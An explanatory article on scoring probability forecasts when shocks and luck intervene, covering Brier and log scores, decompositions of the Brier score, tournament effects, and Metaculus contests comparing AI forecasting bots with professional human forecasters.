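# Fairly scoring AI predictions when unforeseeable events intervene

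## What does a forecast score measure, and where does luck enter?

A probability forecast states the chance, from 0% to 100%, that an event will happen, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow. Meteorologists developed many of the methods for judging these forecasts, and evaluators now use the same methods for forecasts of elections, prices and wars, whether people or AI systems make them. Once the outcome is known, an evaluator scores the forecast by comparing the stated probability with what happened, then ranks forecasters by their average score over many questions.

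Luck affects how scores rank forecasts, because a shock can give a sound forecast a terrible score or a careless forecast an excellent one. A shock is an event from outside the process the forecast describes that changes the outcome and that the forecaster could not influence.

### What a probability states

Suppose an AI system has to forecast in January whether a port will handle more freight this year than last. Trade is growing, and in a year without disasters the chance of a yes is 96%. But the port lies near a geological fault. There is a 5% chance of an earthquake that would close the docks and make the answer no. The right forecast combines the two cases:

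0.95 × 0.96 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.912, or 91.2%.

Because the port and its numbers are hypothetical, we can compare a forecast with the true probability, which nobody knows for a real port.

Philosophers disagree about what a probability like 91.2% means for a year that happens only once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* sets out two readings that suit forecasting. The first treats a probability as a degree of belief, measured by a fair betting price. Someone who believes 91.2% would be equally willing to buy or sell, for 91.2 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if the port beats last year. The second treats it as a measure of how strongly the available evidence supports a yes. On this reading, the right forecast depends on the forecaster's evidence. A seismologist with better instruments might rightly put the earthquake at 20%, and the right forecast for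 that person would then be 76.8%.

A single outcome cannot prove a probability forecast wrong unless the forecast was exactly 0% or 100%. Days before the 2016 US presidential election, a visitor to the website AskPhilosophers asked whether a forecast giving Donald Trump a 99% chance would be proved wrong if Hillary Clinton won. The philosopher Allen Stairs (2016) answered that it would not, because a very improbable event can still happen. A Trump victory would not have confirmed the 99% either, because it would also have been consistent with a forecast of 60%.

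A single outcome still gives a little evidence about which forecast is better. Suppose a rival forgot about earthquakes and put the probability of a yes at 96%, when the right port forecast was 91.2%. A no is 2.2 times as likely under the right forecast as under the rival's (8.8% against 4%), while a yes is about 1.05 times as likely under the rival's. Since the outcome is usually a yes, the evidence in most years very slightly favours the rival.

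### The Brier score and the log score

The most common score for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with yes counting as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better. If the port beats last year, the 91.2% forecast scores (0.912 − 1)² = 0.0077. If it does not, the same forecast scores (0.912 − 0)² = 0.8317, more than a hundred times as high.

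The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is zero for a perfect forecast and negative for any other, so here higher is better. The port forecast scores ln(0.912) = −0.092 after a yes and ln(0.088) = −2.43 after a no. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens scores minus infinity, and their average stays at minus infinity however well they forecast later. Statisticians call their maxim against such forecasts "Cromwell's rule". MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, traces it to Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Scottish army to think it possible that they were mistaken.

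Here are the scores for four forecasts of the port question. The averages weight the score for a yes by its true probability, 91.2%, and the score for a no by 8.8%.

| Forecast | Brier if yes | Brier if no | Brier on average | Log if yes | Log if no | Log on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 91.2% (right) | 0.0077 | 0.8317 | 0.0803 | −0.092 | −2.430 | −0.298 |
| 96% (forgot earthquakes) | 0.0016 | 0.9216 | 0.0826 | −0.041 | −3.219 | −0.320 |
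| 50% | 0.2500 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 | −0.693 | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| 10% (misread the trade figures) | 0.8100 | 0.0100 | 0.7396 | −2.303 | −0.105 | −2.109 |

If the earthquake strikes, the answer is certain to be no, and the forecaster who mistook a growing port for a failing one scores a nearly perfect 0.01. If it does not strike, the right forecast scores 0.0407 on average, and the answer is still occasionally no. The probability of a no is 8.8%, of which 5 percentage points come from the earthquake and 3.8 from ordinary bad years.

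### Why honesty pays

On both scores the right forecast has the best average in the table, and that is by design. Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, wanted a score that forecasters could not game. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that under the existing schemes a forecaster often found it easier to analyse the scoring system than the weather, and so forecast something other than what he expected. Brier's own illustration used ten forecasts of rain, on occasions when rain fell three times. They scored 0.19, against 0.42 for a forecaster who put 30% every time. (Brier added up the squared errors for "rain" and for "no rain", so these figures are twice what the modern yes-or-no version gives.)

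The property Brier wanted is now called propriety. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) defines a scoring rule as proper if no report has a better expected score than the probability the forecaster believes. The rule is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) credits the term to a 1968 paper by Winkler and Murphy and the idea to Good in 1952, if not earlier.

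The proof for the Brier score takes two lines. Let p be the probability that the forecaster believes and q the one that the forecaster reports. The expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = q² − 2pq + p

= (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The term p(1 − p) does not contain q, so the choice of report cannot change it. The square is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. Honest reporting is therefore the only best strategy, which makes the Brier score strictly proper. The log score is also strictly proper.

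Many reasonable-looking scores fail this test, including the unsquared distance between forecast and outcome. A forecaster who believes 91.2% and reports it has an expected distance of 0.912 × 0.088 + 0.088 × 0.912 = 0.161. Reporting 100% instead lowers the expected distance to 0.088. The forecaster can therefore expect a better score by leaving the risk of an earthquake out of the forecast, and the evaluator never learns that the forecaster had considered it.

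### Where the luck sits

Propriety is a statement about averages, and an evaluator sees only one outcome per question. MacKay, a mathematician at the University of York whose department runs prediction contests for football tournaments, splits the score on a single question so that the luck stands by itself. With X for the outcome (1 or 0), p now for the true probability and the sign set so that lower is better, the split is

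(X − q)² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)² + (X − p)(1 − 2q).

The term p(1 − p) is the expected loss of someone who knows the true probability, a fictional person MacKay calls the savant. The term (q − p)² is the excess score, which measures judgement as the additional loss a forecaster should expect from reporting q instead of p. Luck is the term (X − p)(1 − 2q), which averages to zero and is the only one that depends on what happened.

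For the right port forecast, the excess score is zero and the savant's loss is 0.0803. Luck then lowers the loss by 0.0725 if the outcome is yes, or raises it by 0.7515 if the outcome is no. Bold forecasts are exposed to luck in this way even when the boldness is justified. If a forecaster reports 50%, the luck term vanishes because 1 − 2q is zero, and the loss is 0.25 whatever happens.

The savant's loss also differs from question to question. At a port with the same trade outlook but no fault nearby, it would be 0.96 × 0.04 = 0.0384, less than half as much, so a perfect forecaster would look twice as good there as at the port near the fault. This is why Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of situations.

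For any real question, the true probability p is unknown, so an evaluator can compute a forecast's total score but not how much of it is due to skill or luck. All methods of separating the two try to estimate them indirectly.

### Which score suits rare shocks

The choice between the Brier and log scores matters most for small probabilities. Suppose the question is whether the earthquake will happen, and the true probability is 5%. One forecaster reports 0.1% and another reports 10%. Their expected excess Brier scores are almost identical, 0.0024 and 0.0025, because the excess depends only on the distance between the report and the true probability. On the log score, the expected shortfall is 0.148 for the report of 0.1% and 0.017 for the report of 10%, a difference of about nine times. An evaluator who cares about neglected dangers therefore has a reason to prefer the log score, but under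 it a single surprise can outweigh all of a forecaster's other results.

The log score and the Brier score can also rank forecasters differently when a question has more than two possible answers. In an example from MacKay, one player gives Brazil a 50% chance of beating Ghana, 30% of drawing and 20% of losing, while another gives 55%, 45% and 0%. Brazil wins. The log score ranks the second player higher for giving the actual result a higher probability. The Brier score ranks the first player higher because it also penalises the second player's 45% on the draw. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinitely many questions, so an evaluator should choose the rule to fit the purpose, preferably before seeing the results.

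### Three meanings of "unforeseeable"

When a forecast goes badly wrong, the forecaster often argues that nobody could have foreseen the event. This defense can mean at least three things, which deserve different answers.

It may mean that nobody could have known the timing. Earthquakes, hurricanes and strikes belong here: nobody can name the day, but past records give a rough frequency. A good probability already contains an allowance for such events. At the port the allowance is the drop from 96% to 91.2%. So "there was an earthquake" is not by itself an excuse. The forecaster who reported 96% left the allowance out, and the earthquake exposes a real error, if a small one. The forecaster who reported 91.2% made no error, and the remedy for the awful score of 0.83 is a long enough record, in which earthquakes turn up about as often as the forecasts allow. (An evaluator who wants to know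 only how well the system understands trade can ask a conditional question, one that counts only if no earthquake strikes, and the right answer to that is 96%.)

An event may be unforeseeable because nobody had thought of it. Such events are usually called "black swans", after Nassim Taleb's 2007 book. Nobody can give a frequency for one of them in advance, but forecasters can leave a margin for surprises as a class. If unimagined events had turned a yes into a no in 2% of comparable past cases, the port forecast would fall to 0.912 × 0.98, or 89.4%. This margin is crude, and the 2% would be hard to check. When such an event decides a question, the outcome is weak evidence of which of two forecasters understood ports better.

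An event may also surprise a forecaster only because they missed evidence that other people had read, in which case the bad score is deserved. Disasters that look like black swans afterwards often turn out to have been foreseeable, at least in part. *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) places catastrophes on a scale from white through grey to black swans, and rates the COVID-19 pandemic "only grayish", nearer the white end. Microbiology textbooks had warned of such a pandemic twenty years before, and the warning signals grew much stronger in the autumn of 2019.

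A scale seems better than three categories, since the same event can move along it as the forecast date changes. A forecaster in 2015 who allowed for a pandemic at roughly the historical rate could have done little more to predict its timing. One who made the same allowance in January 2020 would have missed relevant evidence. Tetlock and colleagues imagine a US president who, after intelligence briefings in the autumn of 2019, raises the probability of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%. Once the pandemic came, that revision would have improved the Brier score from 0.98 to 0.81 and the log score from −4.6 to −2.3. Both Brier scores look very poor, but 10% could still have been an excellent forecast.

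Researchers disagree about how far anyone can verify skill at such low probabilities. Tetlock's research programme identified "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, using questions that experts had put between 10% and 90% likely. Taleb and others hold that we can learn nothing about extreme events from success on those questions. In their reply, Tetlock and colleagues accept part of this objection. They agree that there are sound statistical reasons to expect the benefit of their methods to shrink towards zero as events get rarer, but nobody yet knows how rare an event must be before the benefit disappears.

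### Small margins between people and machines

These distinctions have become pressing for AI systems because the best ones now forecast about as well as the best people, so large claims rest on small differences in score. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) wrote in November that AI forecasters equal or beat top human performance on traditional questions. In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute described several systems as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters and warned that the results depend on how the questions happened to resolve. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), professionals led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question on that contest's own scale, a gap that chance alone could easily produce. In the port example, forgetting about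 earthquakes worsens a forecaster's expected Brier score by 0.0023, while a single unlucky "no" worsens the score of a forecaster who remembered them by 0.75, over three hundred times as much.

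## How many questions does it take before skill outweighs luck?

An evaluator can reduce the influence of luck by asking more questions, because lucky and unlucky outcomes tend to cancel out over a long record while the penalties for misjudging probabilities add up. We can use MacKay's split of the Brier score to calculate how many questions are needed, at least for hypothetical questions whose true probabilities we know.

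### Luck on one question and on a hundred

The split takes only a little algebra. Write the forecaster's miss, X − q, as (X − p) + (p − q) and square it:

(X − q)² = (X − p)² + 2(X − p)(p − q) + (q − p)².

Because X is either 0 or 1, X² equals X, so (X − p)² is the same as p(1 − p) + (X − p)(1 − 2p). Substituting that and collecting the terms that contain X − p gives

(X − q)² = p(1 − p) + (X − p)(1 − 2q) + (q − p)².

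The first term is the same for everyone who answers the question, so only the luck term and the excess score affect the ranking. The luck term has variance (1 − 2q)²p(1 − p).

MacKay considers a question with a true probability of 50% and a forecaster who is off by 10 percentage points, for example by reporting 60%. That forecaster scores 0.16 after a yes and 0.36 after a no, or 0.26 on average. The savant reports 50% and scores 0.25 whatever happens. The error adds an average of 0.01 per question to the forecaster's score, while luck moves the score on each question by 0.1 in either direction.

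Over N independent questions, the average excess stays at 0.01, but the standard deviation of the average luck shrinks to 0.1/√N. After 100 questions, this standard deviation is 0.01, the same size as the excess. The worse forecaster then beats the savant whenever their average luck is more than one standard deviation better than expected, which happens about 16% of the time. For this to happen, at least 56 of the 100 questions have to fall on the side the forecaster leaned towards, when we would expect 50. After 400 questions, the standard deviation is 0.005, and the worse forecaster's chance of winning drops to about 2%.

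Ten points is a large error for a good forecaster. Smaller errors take far more questions to detect, because halving the error quadruples the number needed. The true probability is 50% throughout the table.

| Typical error | Cost per question | Questions until the worse forecaster wins 16% of the time | Until 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.04 | 25 | 100 |
| 0.10 | 0.01 | 100 | 400 |
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 400 | 1,600 |
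| 0.02 | 0.0004 | 2,500 | 10,000 |

### Comparing two real forecasters

No savant enters real tournaments, and nobody knows p. MacKay therefore compares two forecasters directly. If they report q and q′ on the same question, the difference between their Brier scores is

(X − q)² − (X − q′)² = (q − q′)(q + q′ − 2X).

The outcome X appears only once, multiplied by −2(q − q′), so the variance of the difference is 4(q − q′)²p(1 − p). This still contains the unknown p, but p(1 − p) can never exceed 1/4, so the variance is at most (q − q′)². Averaged over N independent questions, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of at most

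δ/√N,

where δ is the root-mean-square difference between the two sets of forecasts. An evaluator can work out δ from the forecasts alone, before a single question settles.

For two forecasters who typically differ by 0.1, the standard deviation of the lead after 100 questions is at most 0.01. A lead of more than 0.02, or two standard deviations, would therefore be hard to attribute to luck. Few leads are that large, and even if one of the two were the savant, the expected lead would be only 0.01. MacKay won the York department's first tournament, on the 2010 World Cup, by 0.002 over 64 matches, and concludes that the winner probably got lucky.

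The bound is loose when one answer is much more likely than the other. In the port example, one forecaster reports the correct 91.2%, and the other, who forgot about earthquakes, reports 96%. The bound is 0.048/√N, while the true figure is 0.027/√N. Even with the smaller figure, an evaluator would need about 560 unrelated ports to give the correct forecaster a 98% chance of scoring better.

### Why the winner is often not the best forecaster

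With hundreds of contestants instead of two, someone is very likely to have a lucky run. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated a tournament with 300 contestants and 100 questions, whose true probabilities ranged from 5% to 95%. Each contestant's forecasts missed the true probability by a fixed amount, from zero for the best contestant to 0.3 for the worst, and were randomly too high or too low. In one-to-one comparisons, a contestant with no error beat one with an error of 0.1 in 87% of tournaments. But in the full field, the winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the most accurate few never won.

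The best contestants all report almost the same probabilities and get almost the same score, as if they were a single entrant. The many contestants around 100th place each make different errors, so in any one tournament a few will happen to have erred towards the outcomes that occurred.

Aldous illustrates this with 100 questions that all have a true probability of 50%. A perfect forecaster always scores exactly 25. Contestants who are off by 0.1 average 26, with a standard deviation of about 1, and those who are off by 0.2 average 29, with a standard deviation of about 2. Among 300 entrants, somebody will probably score about three standard deviations below their own average. Aldous therefore expects a winning score of around 23, which is better than the perfect forecaster's 25.

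The paradox is strongest when the best contestants are almost perfect. When Aldous made every contestant less accurate, the best forecasters were again the most likely to win, though their advantage was smaller than intuition suggests. The model also assumes that contestants err independently, whereas real forecasters read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction. Skill does persist in practice. Aldous quotes 2015 work by Mellers and colleagues, who found that forecasters promoted to elite teams after a good year maintained their accuracy across hundreds of later questions. Such repeated success is much better evidence of skill than a single win.

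### Prizes that reward exaggeration

Awarding a prize only for first place gives forecasters a reason to misreport their beliefs. Suppose one question remains, the leader and the runner-up both know that its probability is 60%, and the runner-up is 0.1 behind on total Brier score. If both report 60%, they score the same on the question and the runner-up loses. If the runner-up reports 100% instead and the answer is yes, the runner-up scores 0 and the leader scores 0.16, which is enough for the runner-up to overtake. Exaggerating raises the runner-up's chance of winning from zero to 60%, but worsens their expected score on the question from 0.24 to 0.40.

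The Brier score is still proper in this example, but the prize is not proportional to the score, so the forecaster is no longer trying to get the best expected score. Leaders have the opposite temptation, to be more cautious. With a few games left in 2010, MacKay was ahead and switched to more cautious probabilities, which turned out to be close to the bookmakers'. The runner-up, MacKay's head of department, had been copying the bookmakers throughout.

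MacKay's remedies are to pay forecasters in proportion to their scores and to collect every forecast before the tournament starts. Collecting forecasts early prevents late gambles, but honest forecasting is still not the best way to win. In Aldous's tournament of 50% questions, an honest and perfect forecaster cannot score 23, so anyone who cares only about first place has a better chance if they add some random error from the start. Companies that build AI forecasters have the same incentive if first place brings them publicity and fifth place does not.

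### When one shock decides many questions

The arithmetic so far assumes that luck on one question is independent of luck on the others. That assumption fails when a single shock decides many questions.

Suppose the questions fall into clusters of m, and within a cluster the luck on any two questions has correlation r, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they always move together. Let s² be the variance of luck on one question. A cluster's total luck then has variance ms² from the questions taken singly, plus m(m − 1)rs² from the pairs. Together these come to ms²[1 + (m − 1)r], where independent questions would give just ms². So the average over N clustered questions varies as much as an average over

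N / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. This is the effective sample size. For 100 questions in ten clusters of ten, it falls quickly as the correlation rises:

| Correlation r | Effective sample size |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 53 |
| 0.5 | 18 |
| 1 | 10 |

When r is 0.5, the forecaster in MacKay's example who is off by 10 points beats the savant about a third of the time over 100 questions, up from 16%. Reducing that to 2% would take 2,200 questions instead of 400. Adding questions about the same events hardly helps, because a cluster can never provide more information than 1/r independent questions, which is two when r is 0.5.

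A rare shock can produce a correlation this high. Suppose two ports have nothing in common except the fault they sit on, and an earthquake has a 5% chance of happening. The probability that both beat last year is 0.95 × 0.96² = 0.876, compared with 0.912² = 0.832 if they were independent. The correlation is therefore (0.876 − 0.832)/0.080, or about 0.55.

Suppose the two port forecasters compete on 100 ports. If the ports are unrelated, the one who forgot about earthquakes wins about 21% of the time. If ten ports lie on each of ten faults, the forgetful forecaster wins about 54% of the time. There is a 60% chance that no earthquake strikes any of the faults, and then the forgetful forecaster usually wins by a little. When an earthquake strikes, all ten ports on that fault close, and the forecaster who remembered earthquakes wins by more. That forecaster still has the better average score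 but loses more tournaments than they win. The effective sample size, about 17 here, implies that the forgetful forecaster should win only 36% of the time. This estimate is too low because the formula accounts for how much luck varies but not for how lopsided it is.

### Resampling by cluster

An evaluator who suspects that questions are related can estimate the uncertainty in a lead by resampling whole clusters of questions. The evaluator draws ten clusters at random from the ten in the data, allowing repeats, keeps every question in each cluster drawn, and recalculates the lead. After thousands of such draws, the share in which the lead reverses shows how uncertain the lead is.

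Suppose an earthquake closed the ten ports on one fault and the other 90 ports all beat last year. The right forecaster leads by 0.0035 per question. That lead reverses in 12% of draws if the evaluator draws single questions, as though they were independent, but in 35% if the evaluator draws clusters, because 35% of those draws leave out the earthquake's cluster.

Resampling cannot account for shocks that did not happen during the tournament. If no earthquake struck, no resample will include one, and the forgetful forecaster's lead will look safer than it is. Resampling is also unreliable with few observations. In 2024 the forecasting platform Metaculus tried it on a bot whose few scored questions were worth about five independent ones, and got a 95% interval of −4 to 10 for the bot's average score. A standard t-test, which allows for small samples, gave −115 to 130.

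It is better to limit exposure to any one event when choosing the questions. An evaluator can cap the number of questions that depend on the same event, spread them over regions and dates, or give related questions less weight. For instance, Metaculus asked which of 15 countries would confirm infections with a strain of mpox by the end of 2024. Many answers would be yes if the strain spread, but most would be no if health authorities contained it.

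Metaculus proposed weighting each question in a group of N logically related questions by log₂(N + 1)/(N + 1). Three related questions then count as 1.5 in total, which matches the effective sample size for a correlation of 0.5. The weights are partly a matter of judgement, but they can change the rankings a good deal. One bot that had done badly on three questions about geomagnetic storms rose from 13th place to 6th once Metaculus applied the weights to them.

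### Bots against professionals

Metaculus has compared AI forecasting bots with professional forecasters six times since July 2024, in a series it now calls FutureEval. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) analyses the spring 2026 contest, in which ten professionals and the bots shared 99 scored questions. The questions were about future events, so the answers could not have been in any bot's training data, and Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots. The professionals had three days for each question and could read one another's forecasts and comments, while the bots answered in the last hour and a half.

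The score for each question is 100 × ln(b/h), where b and h are the probabilities that the bot team and the team of human professionals gave to what happened. If the bots gave it 66% and the humans 60%, the bots gain 9.5 points.

Metaculus also had to choose bots for the team. Picking those that did best on the shared questions would have favoured the lucky ones. In the spring, 173 bots entered, and the average scores of the top ten had 95% intervals about 8.5 points wide. If all 173 had been equally good and their luck had been independent, the top bot would still have finished nearly 6 points above the average. Metaculus therefore ranked the bots on questions that the professionals did not answer, then combined the forecasts of the ten best, usually by taking the median.

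The table gives the six results. A negative score means the professionals did better. The p-value is the probability that two equally good teams would show a gap at least this large by luck.

| Contest | Bot team's average score | 95% interval | p (two-sided) |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 0.036 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 0.079 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 0.001 |
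| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 0.00001 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 | 0.49 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 | 0.935 |

(The spring p-value is double the one-sided 0.247 that Wilson gave, and the summer interval follows from the gap and its p-value.)

The professionals were clearly ahead in three of the first four contests. The bots' improvement since then is too large to be luck, because the intervals for mid-2025 and spring 2026 are far from overlapping. Differences between each season's questions may explain some of the change, but they can't easily explain a swing of almost 19 points.

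The last two results are much weaker evidence about who is better now. The p-value of 0.935 means that a gap of 0.26 points, or even several points either way, is well within what luck produces. It is not the probability that the teams are equal. Across the interval, the bots could be giving anywhere from about 6% less to about 6% more probability to what happened than the professionals do. If the summer contest had around 100 shared questions, as the spring one did, confirming a true lead of 0.26 points would take some 60,000 questions. The step from −1.25 to −0.26 is no evidence of further progress either, since Wilson puts its p-value at 0.784.

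A few questions can dominate these averages. In the spring, the professionals outscored the bots on 64% of the questions but finished only 1.25 points ahead, because the bots won many of their questions by larger margins. Partway through the 2024 contest, one of Metaculus's own bots ranked first against the professionals but 40th among the bots. On a question about a music award, it had given a 1% chance of yes, while the median bot gave 62%. The answer was yes, and the bot lost 383 points on a question that Metaculus had not asked the professionals.

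The spring intervals also treat the shared questions as independent and give each full weight. If some questions depended on the same events, the true uncertainty is greater.

Individual rankings are even harder to interpret because they involve so many comparisons. In the summer, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. This suggests the best people may still be slightly ahead of the best single bots. But the top ten scores are close, and a different hundred questions could easily change the order.

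### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is an open tournament in which people and AI systems forecast a new batch of topical questions each week. Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) puts the total at about fifty questions a season. Metaculus (2026) offered $5,000 in prizes for the autumn edition. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and an AI from the company Preseen came third. In September, Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported that an AI had won the Cup for the first time.

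De Neufville, who works with Preseen, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that a few weeks earlier, on 20 August, a bot called laertes led with 661 points, ahead of two people with 621 and 588. If the top two scores differed from question to question as much as the two teams' did in the spring FutureEval contest, luck would give the gap between them a standard deviation of about 130 points over fifty questions. The bot's 40-point lead is less than a third of that.

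Standings taken before a tournament ends can also favour forecasters who overestimate the chance of a yes. A question about whether something will happen by a deadline can settle early only if the answer is yes. Suppose each such question has a 20% chance of a yes. On those that settle early, a forecaster who correctly reported 20% gets a Brier score of 0.64, while one who reported 50% gets 0.25, where lower is better. The first forecaster moves ahead only once the deadlines pass and the other questions settle as no.

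The final result avoids that problem, but it still comes from about fifty questions and a very large field. More than 1,100 people entered the spring Cup, though only 54 answered most of the questions. Given Aldous's simulations, the winner of such a contest, human or machine, need not be its best forecaster. De Neufville compares the Cup to an exhibition rather than a strict head-to-head test. Alexander cites it as evidence that AI forecasters "equal or beat" the best people. The Cup is good evidence that they equal the best people, but it is too small to establish that they beat them.

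The number of AI systems near the top is more informative than who won. On 20 August they held five of the first ten places, which would be very unlikely if none of them forecast as well as strong human competitors. But their results are not independent, because many bots rely on the same language models. When Metaculus surveyed bot makers after its spring contest, the ten highest-placed outside developers who replied had all used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model. If such a model happens to favor the correct answer on a question with a surprising outcome, several bots move up the rankings together.

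## What do the parts of a Brier score show?

Two forecasters can earn the same average Brier score for different reasons. One may separate likely events from unlikely ones very well but state probabilities that are too extreme, while the other states sensible probabilities but gives nearly the same one to every question. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy published a formula that distinguishes these cases by splitting the average score into three terms: uncertainty, resolution and reliability. The uncertainty term does not measure luck, despite its name, and a shock can change all three terms.

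### Murphy's three terms

The evaluator first groups the questions by the probability the forecaster reported. Let f be the probability reported in a group, o the share of that group's questions that resolved yes, and b the base rate, or the share of all questions that resolved yes.

The algebra that proves the Brier score proper also works with observed frequencies in place of true probabilities, so the average score in a group is exactly

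(f − o)² + o(1 − o).

Hebling Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition*, credits this step to a 1963 paper by Sanders. The second part, o(1 − o), is the variance of the outcomes within the group, and it can be split again. The variance of all the outcomes together, b(1 − b), equals the average variance within groups plus the variance between groups, which is the average of (o − b)². Substituting this and averaging over all the questions gives

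Brier score = b(1 − b) − average of (o − b)² + average of (f − o)²

= uncertainty − resolution + reliability.

Uncertainty is the score a forecaster would get by reporting the base rate on every question. It is highest, at 0.25, when half the questions settle as yes, and zero when they all settle the same way. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, attribute it to the forecasting environment rather than the forecaster. Uncertainty is the same for two forecasters who answer the same questions, so it cancels when their scores are compared. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) show in *Foresight Arena* that the whole difference between their scores then comes from resolution and reliability.

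Resolution lowers the score. It is large when questions that got high forecasts settled as yes at a very different rate from questions that got low ones, in either direction. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) gives the extreme case of a classifier that is certain and wrong every time. That classifier has the highest possible resolution, but its reliability term and Brier score are both 1.

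Reliability is the penalty for poor calibration. Despite the name, zero is the best value.

### Where a shock ends up

Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to ten questions and 20% to ten others, and eight of the first group and two of the second settle as yes. The base rate is 50%, so uncertainty is 0.25. Each group's frequency is 30 points from the base rate, so resolution is 0.3² = 0.09. Reliability is zero because each group's frequency matches its forecast. The Brier score is therefore 0.25 − 0.09 + 0 = 0.16.

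Now suppose a shock turns three of the eight yeses into noes. The score rises to 0.25, even though the forecasts are the same and were just as good when the forecaster made them. In the last column of the table, a different shock helps the forecaster by turning the two yeses in the 20% group into noes.

| | No shock | Three yeses at 80% become noes | Two yeses at 20% become noes |
|---|---|---|---|
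| Uncertainty | 0.25 | 0.2275 | 0.24 |
| Resolution | 0.09 | 0.0225 | 0.16 |
| Reliability | 0 | 0.045 | 0.02 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

The harmful shock looks like poor calibration and lost resolution. The helpful shock looks like an unearned gain in resolution. The harmful shock also lowers uncertainty, because 35% of the questions now settle as yes instead of 50%, which makes the outcomes less varied. Uncertainty measures how mixed the outcomes were, so an unlucky forecaster can have a low value or a high one.

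None of the terms in Murphy's formula can isolate luck. MacKay's split uses true probabilities, but Murphy's formula uses observed frequencies (o), which already include the effects of luck.

Comparing forecasters on the same questions does not remove the problem. Someone who reported 50% on all twenty questions would score 0.25 with or without the harmful shock. The shock turns the skilled forecaster's 0.09 lead over that person into a tie. The skilled forecaster still has better resolution, by 0.0225, but the one who always reported 50% now has better reliability by the same amount.

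An evaluator who ran a statistical test would probably fault the forecaster too. If the ten questions were independent and each had an 80% chance of a yes, five or fewer yeses would occur only 3.3% of the time, which looks like good evidence of overconfidence. But the evidence is much weaker if one event decided three of the questions, and the evaluator can't tell whether one did without knowing what happened in the world.

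### Small groups exaggerate two of the terms

Even without a shock, the terms are misleading when groups are small. In a group of n independent questions with true probability p, the observed frequency varies around p with variance p(1 − p)/n. A perfectly calibrated forecaster with ten questions at 80% and ten at 20% therefore has an expected reliability term of 0.16/10 = 0.016, although the true value is zero. The same random variation raises the expected resolution from 0.09 to 0.098. With 100 questions in each group, the expected reliability term would fall to 0.0016.

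The problem is worst for a forecaster who never repeats a probability. Each group then contains one question, so its frequency is either 0% or 100%. Regardless of the forecaster's skill, resolution equals uncertainty, as if the forecaster had sorted the events perfectly, and the reliability term equals the entire Brier score.

Stephenson (2008) notes that the original decomposition assumed groups of identical forecasts, whereas evaluators now commonly put neighbouring probabilities into bins. Early studies didn't need bins because weather forecasters used a few round numbers, such as 10% and 20%. Wide bins give steadier frequencies but ignore differences between the forecasts inside them, so the decomposition's three terms no longer add up exactly to the Brier score.

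*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how a useful forecast can look badly calibrated when only a few predictions share the same probability. A hundred cardinals are choosing one of themselves as pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five favourites and about 0.5% to each of the others. One of the favourites wins, so 20% of the 10% predictions come true. No result could have made those five predictions look calibrated, because the share that came true could only be 0% or 20%.

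Murphy's full decomposition is fairer to the informed forecaster than calibration alone. The reliability term worsens from 0 to 0.0005, but resolution rises from 0 to 0.0019, so the Brier score improves from 0.0099 to 0.0085.

### Correcting the bias

*A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score* (Ferro and Fricker, 2012) showed that the usual formulas for the score's parts give biased estimates of the values that a very long record would produce. The correction is to estimate the squared gap between forecast and observed frequency that chance alone would produce, and subtract it. For a group of n questions with observed frequency o, that estimate is o(1 − o)/(n − 1).

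After the harmful shock, this comes to 0.25/9 = 0.028 for the 80% group and 0.16/9 = 0.018 for the 20% group, or 0.023 on average. The corrected reliability term is 0.045 − 0.023 = 0.022, about half the original. Without the shock, it would be 0 − 0.018 = −0.018, although the true value cannot be negative. This happens because the observed frequencies matched the forecasts more closely than chance usually allows. The correction also does not work for groups with only one question. It assumes that outcomes are independent, so it subtracts too little when one shock has decided several of them.

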